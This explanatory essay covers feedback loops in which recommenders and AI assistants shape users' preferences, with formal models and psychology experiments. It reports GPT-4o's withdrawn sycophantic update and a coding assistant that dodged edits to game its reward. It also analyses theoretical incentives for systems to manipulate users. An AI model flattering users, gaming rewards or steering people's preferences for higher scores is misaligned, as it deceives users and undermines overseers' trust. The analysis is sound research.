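# How AI Systems and Their Users Shape Each Other: Preference Feedback Loops and Why Designers Rarely Model Them

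## What is the feedback loop between an AI system and its users?

Many AI systems adjust to the people who use them. A video app ranks clips by what its viewers watched before, and companies that run chatbots train new versions partly on how people rated the old ones. AI systems can also influence their users, since what people see and read may alter what they like, believe or ask for next. When both happen, they form a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change its users and the users' later behaviour changes the system. Much of the research on these loops concerns recommender systems, which select and rank items such as videos, posts or products for each user. Newer research concerns AI assistants, the conversational systems that run on large language models.

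For example, a short-video app might show a clip about bread to a viewer who has no interest in baking but happens to watch it to the end. The app logs the view and uses it as a training example, and the retrained system puts two more baking clips into the next feed. The viewer watches those too. A few weeks later, the viewer owns a sourdough starter and searches for baking videos unprompted. This closes the loop, because the viewer now wants something new and the new searches go into the next round of training.

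Engineers have described in detail the half of this cycle in which the system learns from its users. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) presents a recommender from ByteDance, the company that created TikTok. One queue records what users do, such as clicks and likes, and another records the data that describe each user and item. A program joins the two into training examples, training machines update the model, and the updates reach the live service at intervals of minutes. The updates are this frequent because a user's interests can change from one minute to the next. Liu and colleagues call this change "concept drift" and treat it as a property of the data that the system has to track. Their design covers how users change the system, but the feed's effect on users' tastes is much harder to observe.

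### Preferences, behaviour and engagement

A preference is what a person would choose or value. Researchers and machines can't observe preferences directly, so they infer them from what people do or say. An opinion is a judgement about how things are or ought to be, such as that a tax is unfair. Behaviour is what people visibly do, such as clicking, buying or typing a question. The three can easily differ, as when people watch videos that annoy them or skip things they would say they value.

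Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, criticise earlier research for, among other things, confusing behaviour with preference. They describe a loop with three parts: what users engage with, what the system shows them, and what they think. The algorithm controls only how engagement affects what the system shows. Human psychology and the rest of society govern how what users see affects their thinking, and how their thinking affects what they engage with. A company can therefore redesign its ranking and still have limited control over the loop.

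A preference shift is any change in a person's preferences, whatever its cause. An induced preference shift is the part of that change that would not have happened without the system, or under some stated alternative system. If a friend was about to give the new baker a sourdough starter anyway, the feed may have induced very little of the shift.

Recommenders mostly work with engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, watch time, likes or return visits. The live short-video system behind *RECAP* (2026), a method for writing profiles of viewers, counts a view as engagement if it lasts more than seven seconds or reaches the end of the clip. A clip that appears on the screen and gets less than that counts against similar clips. Under this rule, a viewer who watched for eight seconds in horror would be recorded as interested. X, formerly Twitter, published the code of its "For You" feed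 on 20 January 2026, as PPC Land reported. According to xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm*, the description that accompanies the code, a model predicts the probability that a user will engage with each post, and a weighted combination of such predictions sets the ranking.

To make these predictions, a recommender often represents each user and item as an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map. Training moves users closer to the items they engaged with, and the system recommends items near each user.

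Other systems learn through reinforcement learning, in which each output receives a reward (a number that scores it) and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Assistants can be trained this way on human feedback, where people rate or compare answers and their judgements supply some or all of the reward. A system's optimization horizon is how far into the future it counts rewards. A myopic system optimizes only the immediate response.

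In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because the new version flattered people. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. But optimizing for the long term is not automatically safer, because a system that counts later rewards may earn more of them by changing the user.

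### Two coupled systems

Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, give the loop a mathematical form, which they call a formal interaction model. They start with a single system that changes over time, in steps numbered t:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

y(t) = g(x(t), u(t), w(t))

Here x is the internal state, u is the input from outside, y is the output that others can observe, and w is any disturbance, such as noise. The state update f gives the next state, and g turns the state into an output.

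An interaction model has one such pair of equations for the AI system and another for each user. The AI system's output is the user's input at the same step, and the users' outputs become the AI system's input at the next step. In a video feed, the recommender's state is its estimate of each viewer's interests, and its output is the next video. The viewer's state is their actual preferences, and their output is watch time or clicks. *RECAP* gives a clear example of f for the AI system, computing each new profile of a viewer from the previous profile and the latest batch of watched clips.

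Dean and colleagues also require that the user's state update depend meaningfully on the AI system's output. This excludes much of what people call feedback loops. Suppose a viewer has always liked jazz and always will. The recommender begins with a vague estimate of the viewer's taste, offers some jazz, records the clicks, and offers more, until the feed is nearly all jazz. The clicks shaped later recommendations and the feed narrowed, but only the recommender's estimate of the viewer changed. Dean and colleagues accept that simulations of this kind contain a loop, but leave them out of their survey because the simulated viewers never change.

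An estimate that has drifted from a viewer's stable taste can look the same from outside as a change in the taste itself, but the two problems need different fixes. A more varied feed gives the viewer a chance to correct a wrong estimate. When the taste has changed, even a perfectly accurate estimate will only reproduce the new taste.

Some of the best-known measurements of feeds cover only how the system responds to its users. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) analysed 9.2 million video views from histories donated by 347 TikTok users. It counted a video as personalized if it matched the user's earlier activity, for example by sharing a hashtag with a video the user had liked. By that rule, between 30% and 50% of the first thousand videos followed the user's inferred interests, and likes and follows contributed most to the matching. Such figures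 go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that audits of the platform are hard to reproduce and stay valid only for a short time. In its own tests with automated accounts, liking videos at random led the feed to explore new topics, and likes personalized the feed only when the account had defined interests. Neither study measured how the feed changes its users, and tests with automated accounts cannot do so because those accounts have no tastes to change.

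### A worked example: boredom

Dean and colleagues illustrate the stronger kind of loop with a viewer who gets bored. The viewer's state is attention. At each step, half of it fades and the quality of the current video tops it up:

next attention = 0.5 × attention + video quality

watch time = video quality × attention

If quality stays at q, attention settles at 2q, the level that equals half of itself plus q. Watch time then settles at q × 2q, or 2q².

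Now let the platform double the quality from 1 to 2. Attention starts at 2 and needs time to respond.

| Step | Quality | Attention | Watch time | Watch time if attention stayed at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| First step after | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Third | 2 | 3.5 | 7 | 4 |
| Fourth | 2 | 3.75 | 7.5 | 4 |
| Long run | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

Doubling the quality doubles watch time at first and quadruples it in the long run. A model with fixed users (the last column) gets the first step right but misses two thirds of the eventual rise, predicting a gain of 2 when the true gain is 6. If the platform instead halves quality to save money, watch time halves at once and eventually falls to a quarter of its original level, so a short test would make the cheaper videos look much less harmful than they are.

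The 0.5 is illustrative, not measured, and attention is not quite a preference. But the same structure applies if we replace attention with a liking for baking videos or trust in a news source. The platform measures only watch time, not the viewer's internal state, which drives the long-run result.

### How users change an AI assistant

A recommender has one obvious route back from its users, the engagement log. An assistant has several, and they differ enormously in speed.

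The fastest feedback loop operates within a single conversation. A language model bases each reply on the whole exchange so far, so a request like "make it shorter" changes the next answer without any training. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *UPSHIFT* that many preferences become visible only when someone sees a first answer and asks for a revision. Users also adjust to the chatbot. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), a conceptual account of how people respond to chatbots, describes users learning which phrasings get useful replies and how to work around a chatbot's limits, with most of that learning happening over longer periods of use.

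Stored memory carries the effect from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory developed. From April 2024, ChatGPT could save particular facts, mostly when a user gave a strong cue such as "remember". In April 2025, the company added a background process that draws on past chats and selects what to keep, and in 2026 it replaced this with a more capable version. A remark about hotels in one chat can now shape a travel plan two months later, even if the user never asked ChatGPT to remember it.

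Besides using memory, a system can personalize without retraining by adjusting the model's internal activity. Wang and colleagues recorded how this activity changed between a model's first answer and its answer after a user's feedback, averaged the changes over the user's past sessions, and added the average back in when the model was given a new question. In blind comparisons on new topics, the best setting raised the smaller model's score on the Elo scale, a chess rating system, from 1364 to 1605, a gap that normally means winning about four comparisons in five. However, the 40 users were simulated, and another language model judged the answers on their behalf.

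Personal context can also change an answer that ought to stay the same. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, studied sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. They gave 14 models messages that invited agreement, with and without a synthetic user's profile placed just before the message. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. The experiment had no human users, so it could not measure whether the extra agreement changes anyone's mind.

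Users also influence a system through its training, which is slower but affects everyone who uses it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines many reward signals in training, and that the withdrawn GPT-4o update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) also allows the company to train future Claude models on consumer chats if the user agrees, in which case it may keep the data for five years instead of 30 days.

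In public data, human judgements push an assistant towards agreement less than one might expect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections in which people had chosen between answers. In one, people chose the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. In another, the two were almost level, at 15.8% and 14.3%, and the lean towards agreement was often largest where the user was right. These findings are compatible with OpenAI's experience, because clicks from live users are a different kind of data, and even a weak lean can matter once training optimizes for it and the signals that opposed it lose weight.

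This route has usually taken months. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly its first year. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, is an exception. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how it turns users' reactions to its coding assistant into rewards and can release a retrained version every five hours. This speed brings its own risks. At one point the assistant began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalize it for code it never wrote. The amount of editing fell until engineers changed the reward.

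The slowest feedback route is through published text. People write with an assistant's help or pick up its phrasing, and some of what they publish ends up in the training data of later models. This takes months at least, and no single user can see it happen. *Social Physics* (2026) mentions the extreme case, in which such feedback makes generative models collapse, meaning their output loses quality and variety.

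Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, offer a theory of this route with three quantities: human cognitive capacity, the quality of shared data, and the capability of models. In their simulations, heavy reliance on AI tips all this into a state with little diversity. The work contains no measurements, and the decline on the human side is largely an assumption. Their equation for human capacity H is

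dH/dt = a(1 − u) − buH + r

where u is the share of thinking that people hand over to AI, r is outside help such as education, and a and b are positive constants. H must settle at a lower level whenever u is higher. The capability of the model appears nowhere in this equation, and the modeller sets u by hand. By the condition that Dean and colleagues impose, the human half of the loop is still open.

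### Coevolution

With shared text and shared models, one person's choices affect what other people see. In *Human-AI coevolution*, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) use "coevolution" to mean the continuous influence of people and algorithms on each other, both for individual users and across a whole society. People's choices become training data for a system that shapes their later choices, which then become training data too. One of their examples is navigation apps, which can jam a road by sending too many drivers down it, even when the route is sensible for each driver.

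Older media had feedback loops too. Stray and colleagues note that newspapers and cable channels also adjust their coverage to chase ratings, but more slowly. Pedreschi and colleagues accept that technology and society have always shaped each other, but argue that recommenders intensify this in five ways. Recommenders are present on every large platform, persuade better because they personalize, record both the suggestion and the choice that followed, can retrain quickly with little human oversight, and connect vast numbers of people and items. The argument is plausible, but it concerns how much influence recommenders could have, and their actual influence has to be measured.

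Few studies are set up to measure the feedback loop in both directions. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of 50 works on people and AI working together, found adaptation in 27 of them. The AI system adapted to the person in eight, the person adapted to the AI system in twelve, and both changed in seven.

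## How can a system change what users want without being built to?

A recommender that only tries to predict what people like can still change what they like, because seeing an item affects the person who sees it. Psychologists have studied several such effects, mostly outside recommender systems. Their experiments cover one direction of the feedback loop, from what people see to what they then like or say. Mathematical models add the other direction, in which the system adjusts to the changed user, but the modellers assumed how people respond rather than measuring it.

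### Familiarity and boredom

People tend to like something more after encountering it repeatedly, even if the earlier encounters brought them nothing good. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect. In *Listen, Learn, Like! Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Involved in the Mere Exposure Effect*, a brain-scanning study, 21 listeners gave higher ratings to melodies they had heard 32 times than to melodies they had never heard. Two or eight hearings made no statistically clear difference. A music feed that keeps recommending one singer could likewise make users like that singer more, although its designers only wanted to predict the next play.

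The effect depends on how much people like something to begin with. Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, had people smell the same odours in several sessions. Ratings rose for neutral and mildly pleasant odours but did not change for unpleasant or very pleasant ones. If video works like smell, and it may well not, a feed could more easily get people to like things they feel neutral about than things they dislike.

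Repetition can also bore people. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* describes a two-factor account, in which liking first rises as the viewer learns that the new thing is harmless, then falls with overexposure. According to *Headlines win elections*, a study of made-up news and voting, about ten presentations usually produce a reliable exposure effect, while 30 or more can reverse it for some kinds of material. The melodies were evidently not that kind of material, but in *Changing the Tune*, liking for music that expressed a repeated emotion fell as the number of presentations rose from one to eight.

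Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, point out that boredom creates a negative feedback loop, where more of the same content makes the user want less of it. Familiarity can do the opposite, so designers can't tell from the number of repetitions alone whether repetition is strengthening a taste or weakening it.

### Anchoring on a displayed rating

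Some services show a predicted rating beside an item and later ask the user to rate it. People's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested in three laboratory experiments whether predicted ratings have this effect. *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), in the *DecisionsRecSys11 Proceedings*, gives detailed results. The journal version is *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013).

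In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5. The experimenters told some of them that a recommender system predicted they would give it 1.5, told others 4.5, and told a control group nothing. Both predictions were made up and randomly assigned. The average rating was 3.48 among people who saw the high number before the episode, 2.78 among those who saw the low number before it, and 3.22 in the control group. The gap between the high and low groups was 0.71 standard deviations (Cohen's d), conventionally considered a medium-to-large effect.

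The number had about the same effect when people saw it after the episode but before rating it, with average ratings of 3.43 and 2.88. It can't have worked only by changing how they experienced the episode. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the number probably affects people as they decide on a rating, so it may change their stated rating more than their enjoyment.

People also considered where the prediction came from. When the experimenters described the system as an early test version and its prediction as tentative, the averages were 3.08 and 2.83, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The *DecisionsRecSys11 Proceedings* report this effect as d = 0.16, although their averages and standard deviations imply about 0.27. Either way, viewers seem to have treated the prediction partly as evidence about the show.

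The second experiment used a working recommender and 197 new people. The recommender predicted each person's rating for a show they had not seen, and the experimenters displayed the prediction unchanged, raised by 1.5 points, or lowered by 1.5 points. Ratings were 0.40 points above the original prediction in the raised group and 0.12 points below it in the lowered group (d = 0.53). Showing the unaltered prediction had no detectable effect compared with showing none.

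In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and the experimenters altered many of the displayed predictions by 0.5 to 1.5 points. On average, ratings moved 0.35 points for every point of alteration. The correlation between the alteration and a person's ratings averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87, so a few people's ratings tended to move slightly in the opposite direction from the alteration.

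*Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, a 2022 review by the same group, puts the general effect at 0.35 stars for each one-star change in the displayed rating. The television experiments suggest a smaller effect of about 0.23 in the first and 0.17 in the second, calculated by dividing the gap between the high and low groups by the three-point difference in the ratings they saw. The review also describes experiments with digital songs, where raising the displayed rating by one star increased what people would pay by almost 20%, even after they had listened to a sample.

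Displayed ratings also affect the data the system learns from. Suppose a system shows a predicted rating of 4.5 stars to someone who would otherwise give 3, and the person gives 3.5. The prediction now looks more accurate than it was, and the inflated rating becomes a training example. The review calls this "preference pollution". However, the three experiments did not retrain a system on the altered ratings, so they measured only the system's effect on its users.

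Anchoring probably matters less in a feed that doesn't show predicted ratings. According to Adomavicius and colleagues, lists of top recommendations without ratings did not discernibly bias people's later judgements. Researchers have rarely checked whether anchoring lasts beyond the session, according to the review, so a shifted rating is weak evidence of a lasting preference shift.

### Existing views and known options

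People often judge new material by what they already think. Someone who favours a tax may read a mixed report on it, accept the favourable half, find fault with the rest and end up more confident. Because of this tendency, called biased assimilation, even a balanced selection of articles could strengthen a reader's existing view.

Dean and Morgenstern turn this into a simple rule in which people's preferences move toward content they like and away from content they dislike. They took the rule from earlier mathematical work on polarization and did not test it on people. It also stretches the psychological idea, which concerns how people weigh evidence, to tastes in films and music. Delplanque and colleagues found that unpleasant odours became no more unpleasant with repetition, which is a reason to doubt that disliked content pushes preferences away, at least for simple exposure.

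A recommender can also change what people choose by changing what they believe is available. A viewer can't look for Korean cookery programmes without knowing they exist. Adomavicius and colleagues cite a 2006 newspaper report that roughly two thirds of the films rented on Netflix were ones users might never have considered without a recommendation. People may also forget, or never discover, what the system leaves out.

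In this case the viewer's underlying taste may not have changed. They might always have enjoyed Korean cookery, and a friend's suggestion could have had the same effect as the feed. The engagement log records a new interest whether or not the taste changed. The Netflix figure measures what people rented rather than what they believed was available, so it supports this explanation only indirectly.

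### An illustration: one taste and three feeds

The following illustration uses invented numbers to show how small effects add up. Let a be the strength of a viewer's taste for topic A, from 0 to 1, and let q be A's share of the feed. After each session, the taste moves a tenth of the way towards the feed:

next a = a + 0.1(q − a)

The viewer starts at a = 0.6. If the feed matches the taste exactly, so that q = a, nothing moves. If the feed always gives A half the space, the taste drifts to 0.5. A third feed gives extra weight to the favourite:

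q = a² / (a² + (1 − a)²)

With a = 0.6, this gives q = 0.36 / 0.52, or about 0.69. The taste then rises to 0.609, which raises q at the next session, and so on.

| Sessions | Taste with a matching feed | Taste with a half-and-half feed | Taste with a feed that overweights the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| 30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

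The third feed has no goal for the viewer's taste. It shows more of whatever the viewer currently prefers, as a feed ranked by predicted clicks might, and the viewer's taste rises towards 1. Under the same formula, a viewer who started at 0.4 would drift towards 0.

But the result depends just as much on the viewer. If repetition bored them, their taste might move away from the feed's share by a tenth of the gap. The third feed would then bring it back to 0.5.

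### When interest runs away

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, worked out when such a process has no natural limit. They represent a user's interest in an item as a number, positive for liking and negative for dislike, and call interest "degenerate" if it eventually moves arbitrarily far from its starting point. Their simplest version is

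next interest = (1 + k) × interest + b

where k sets how strongly current interest affects the next change, and b is a constant push. If k lies between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k. If k is above 0, interest grows exponentially unless it starts exactly at the balance point. The earlier example from Dean and colleagues, in which a viewer's attention halves at each step and video quality tops it up, is this equation with k = −0.5 and b equal to the quality. That is why attention settled at twice the quality. With k = 0.1 and b = 0, an interest of 1 would pass 100 after 49 steps.

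Jiang and colleagues also prove two theorems about an item that the system never stops showing, when interest in it changes partly at random. In the weaker theorem, interest eventually exceeds any limit in one direction or the other. This holds if interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain threshold and some chance of falling when it is below it, and if the randomness meets a technical condition. In the stronger theorem, interest moves to one extreme and stays there. This also requires that each change in interest has a maximum size, and that at both extremes the average change is outwards by at least some fixed amount.

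They describe the conditions for degeneracy as very mild, which is true of the weaker theorem. But that theorem also covers interest that rises or falls by coin toss, with no reinforcement. The stronger theorem is closer to what people usually mean by runaway interest, and its conditions are more demanding. The outward push must never fade, however extreme the interest becomes, which excludes anyone who eventually gets bored.

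In a simulation of the recommender's effect, a user saw five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. For some items, a click raised the user's interest by a small fixed amount and a pass lowered it by the same amount. For the others, the effects were reversed. Four of the five recommenders tested soon concentrated on the five items that clicks reinforced most. The fifth chose items at random, and the user's interests still drifted, but much more slowly.

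A recommender with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests moved those interests further from their starting point than two standard algorithms that had to learn from clicks. Continued random exploration and a steadily growing supply of new items were the most effective ways to limit this drift. But an "item" in this model can also be a whole category, in which case new clips in an existing category, such as baking, would not count as new items.

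All of this assumes that people reinforce their interests as the equations describe. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe interest directly, so testing the theory would require a good proxy. They also treat items as independent, so a growing taste for bread videos doesn't affect the taste for cake videos.

### A system that generalizes from one item to the next

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues object to this independence in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021), because many recommenders work by treating a reaction to one item as information about similar ones. Their model uses matrix factorization, a standard method that gives each user and item a list of numbers called an embedding, u for the user and x for the item. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the item's score, s. A score of zero means a predicted 50% chance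 that the user will like the item. The system shows high-scoring items more often and adjusts u after the user reacts.

The assumption about people is that they drift. When the score is positive, the user is somewhat more likely to enjoy the item than the system predicts, and when it is negative, somewhat less likely. The extra amount depends on

r(s) = K × s × e^(−s²)

where K is about 2.33. This function is largest for moderate scores and fades for extreme ones, on the reasoning that people with firm opinions change little. On the positive side, that roughly fits the odour results, in which mildly pleasant smells gained from repetition and very pleasant ones did not.

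The size of the drift is also an assumption. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), a plain-language account of the model, describes the drift as a "slight inclination" to reinforce opinions. But for an item with a score of 0.5, the system predicts a 62% chance of liking, while the formula gives a true chance of 79% for a user in the middle of the sensitivity scale.

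Kalimeris and colleagues prove that if the items vary along every dimension of the model, each average update lengthens the user's preference vector u, unless the user has no preferences at all, in which case u doesn't change. If the item features are also uncorrelated, every nonzero score moves further from zero, so likes and dislikes both strengthen.

This proof depends mainly on the drift assumption. The model defines what the user likes only in relation to the system's prediction, and the user is always a little keener on a liked item than the system predicts. When the system raises its prediction, the user becomes keener again. The user has no independent taste at which the process could settle. The proof shows what follows if people keep drifting in this way, but it provides no evidence that they do.

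The simulations have the same limit, because the model generated every change in users' tastes. Some used 100,000 artificial items. Others started from real film and song ratings, but the real data supplied only the users' initial tastes and the features of the films and songs. In all of the simulations, the chance of liking an item moved towards 1 if its score was positive and towards 0 if its score was negative.

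Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment on Facebook with about 37,000 users in each group. For three weeks, the platform showed one group fewer videos with borderline nudity, choosing people for whom such videos had made up more than a quarter of what they saw. Likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. This suggests that the videos had been putting people off, and that they may never have wanted so many. It doesn't show that the feed had created a taste for them.

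### Preferences that follow the recommendation

In the model of Dean and Morgenstern, the user's preferences p and each item q are arrows of length 1. The user's liking for an item, p·q, is 1 if the two arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. After each recommendation, the preference becomes

p + η(p·q)q

rescaled to length 1, where η sets how easily the user changes. A liked item pulls the arrow towards itself and a disliked item pushes it away, in proportion to the strength of feeling.

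Dean and Morgenstern prove that if the system keeps recommending one item that the user likes even slightly, the user's preference converges on that item. With η = 0.1, for example, a liking of 0.6 rises to 0.89 after 10 recommendations and 0.997 after 30, and even a liking of 0.1 reaches 0.87 after 30. A system can therefore get high ratings while learning almost nothing about its user, because it only has to find one item the user likes slightly and keep recommending it.

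Recommending the item that best matches a user's taste still changes that taste, unless the match is perfect. Suppose a viewer's taste lies halfway between cookery and travel programmes. A feed of cookery alone pulls the taste towards cookery, but a random, even mixture of the two can hold it near the middle. Dean and Morgenstern prove more generally that a random mixture can keep users' preferences near where they started, if the users become less impressionable over time and the system knows their initial preferences and has suitable items on all sides of them. When a system serves many users from the same few items, each user's taste collapses towards a nearby item, which also affects diversity across the population.

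These results are mostly proofs, illustrated with small simulations, and include no human data. The rule leaves out boredom and assumes that preferences change only in response to recommendations. It also assumes that people's behavior accurately reflects what they like.

### Creators who adapt to the ranking

All three models leave out the people who make the content. Creators can see which videos reach an audience, and those who depend on that audience have a reason to make more of the same. If a ranking favours baking clips, some travel creators may switch to baking, and viewers then have less travel to choose from even if their tastes never changed. This could also weaken the remedies in the models, because a growing supply of items helps less if the new items resemble the old ones, and a mixture that holds a taste steady needs good items on every side of that taste. Dean and Morgenstern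 mention a simulation study that uses reinforcement learning to handle such effects on creators. Measurements on real platforms are needed to tell how strongly creators respond and how much that changes what viewers want.

### Influence or learning?

A taste that grows with exposure may be good. Someone who hears a lot of jazz may learn to follow an improvisation and enjoy it more, and few people would call that manipulation. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* describes experiments that linked the effect of repeated exposure to learning, which people find rewarding in itself. The change can still be an induced preference shift, because the listener might never have heard jazz without the recommender. "Induced" refers to the origin of the change, whether it is good or bad for the listener.

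The models can't settle this objection because they represent discovering a taste, developing one and being pushed into one as a rise in the same number. They can show whether a given feed would keep a preference steady or drive it to an extreme, assuming people respond to it according to a given rule.

They also suggest a test. If exposure only helps people find out what they already like, its effect should fade once they know the alternatives well. Under Dean and Morgenstern's rule with a constant η, repetition keeps pulling people towards whatever the system shows, however well they know the alternatives. An experiment could take people who know both jazz and folk music, play them only one for a long time, then measure how much they like each. A lasting shift would be evidence that exposure does more than reveal existing tastes. The shift could still come from a deeper appreciation of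 the music, and the listeners would have to judge for themselves whether they were glad of it.

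## When does a system score higher by changing its users?

If a music feed's score includes next month's clicks as well as the next one, and jazz fans click more reliably than other people, the feed can raise its score by turning a listener into a jazz fan. Changing the listener's taste would not raise a score that counted only the next click. A system has an influence incentive when its best-scoring behaviour includes changing the user's preferences.

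The argument for expecting such incentives has four steps:

1. Some preferences are easier to satisfy or predict than others. A viewer who wants one football team's highlights is easier to serve than a viewer who wants to be surprised.
2. What a system shows people can move them from one preference to another, at least slightly.
3. A system with a long optimization horizon gets credit for later engagement as well as for the next click.
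4. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns more reward, including behaviour that earns it by moving people towards the easier preferences.

For this to happen, training only has to pick up that certain early recommendations tend to precede high engagement later. Nobody has to intend it, and the system doesn't need a concept of manipulation. According to *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021), the computer scientist Stuart Russell made an early version of this argument in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*.

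Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that a recommender can predict clicks more accurately either by modeling its users better or by making them more predictable. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" for cases where an algorithm changes the data it will later receive. A recommender can do this by changing what its users like or by driving some of them away, which changes the audience.

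They also distinguish three claims that are easy to confuse. An incentive is "present" if some behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is "revealed" to a learner if that learner would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and "hidden" if not. It is "pursued" if the learner behaves that way. For example, a recommender might score better if its least predictable users left. A learner with no data on who comes back can't learn this, so the incentive is present but hidden.

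### A user whose judgement changes

Engineers usually describe reinforcement learning as a Markov decision process. At each step the system observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The rule that assigns the rewards stays the same throughout. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

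(S, Θ, A, T, R_θ)

S is the set of outside states and A the set of actions. Θ is the set of states of mind the user could be in, where a state of mind θ covers anything that affects the user's judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. R_θ is the reward as a user in state θ would judge it. The transition function T gives the probability of the next outside state and the next state of mind together:

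T(s(t+1), θ(t+1) | s(t), θ(t), a(t))

The system's action a(t) can therefore change the person who will judge its later actions.

The same action may now be good according to one θ and bad according to another, so a designer has to choose which θ to judge it by. Training a recommender on clicks settles this choice by default. Each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment, so the system adds up judgements made with preferences that may be changing. Carroll and colleagues call this total the real-time reward, one of eight objectives they compare.

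In the paper's main example, a system can either show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories at first, so the first showing earns the system −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later showing earns 100. Doing nothing earns 10 per step as long as Bob hasn't become a conspiracy theorist.

| Steps counted | Total from showing conspiracy theories at every step | Total from doing nothing |
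|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

The system scores highest by leaving Bob alone if its horizon is one or two steps, and by changing him if its horizon is three or more. Bob's original objection lowers the total only once, and later rewards soon outweigh it. This result depends on the invented payoffs. If the changed Bob gave a reward of only 10 for each showing, changing him would never score as high as leaving him alone.

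The figure of 10 for doing nothing comes from another example in the paper's appendix. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates the first nudge, but it energizes her, and from then on she wants more of them. Many people would object to what happens to Bob but be less sure about Diana. The two examples have the same mathematical structure and payoffs, so we can use the mathematics to identify an influence incentive but not to judge whether the influence is bad.

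### Why long horizons favour influence

Carroll and colleagues say a system influences a user if the user's states of mind follow a different course, or have different probabilities, than they would if the system did nothing. This is close to an induced preference shift. An influence incentive exists if every best-scoring policy (a rule for choosing actions) influences the user. The definition includes accidental side effects, so a feed could meet it without gaining anything from the change.

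Their theorem deals with the case where the system does gain. It assumes a finite setting without randomness, in which the user is either unchanged or changed. The system can reach a point where one particular action changes the user, and the change is permanent. Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step over an endless run. Once the horizon is long enough, an influence incentive exists if some policy π satisfies

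r̄(π, s′, θ_changed) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ_unchanged) > ε

Here s₀ is the starting state, s′ is the state just after the change, and ε is a positive number. The maximum is over all policies π₀ that never change the user. In words, if the changed user would yield a higher average reward than the system could ever get from the unchanged user, then changing the user is optimal over a long enough horizon.

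The reason is simple. The system pays the cost of changing the user once, but collects the gain at every later step. In Bob's case the gain is 90 a step, which is why influence pays off so quickly. (His example falls slightly outside the theorem, because he returns to his old self if the system stops.)

The theorem doesn't specify how long the horizon must be. If changing users lowers the score at first and the later gain is tiny, the horizon might have to be longer than any real system uses. The theorem also describes the best possible policy, which a real learner may never find.

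### Why a short horizon is no cure

Keeping a system myopic can fail to prevent these problems, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example about clickbait. A recommender can offer ordinary news or a misleading headline. The headline scores higher at first, but it leaves the user disillusioned, so everything the system offers afterwards scores lower. A myopic recommender therefore chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead chooses news, at least until the last step it counts, when later losses no longer affect its score. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning horizons.

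A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, because some take many steps, such as building a habit or teaching a difficult idea. It also gives the system time to make up for the score it loses while influencing the user, as with Bob. Finally, it brings delayed harm into the score, as with clickbait, if that harm eventually affects engagement.

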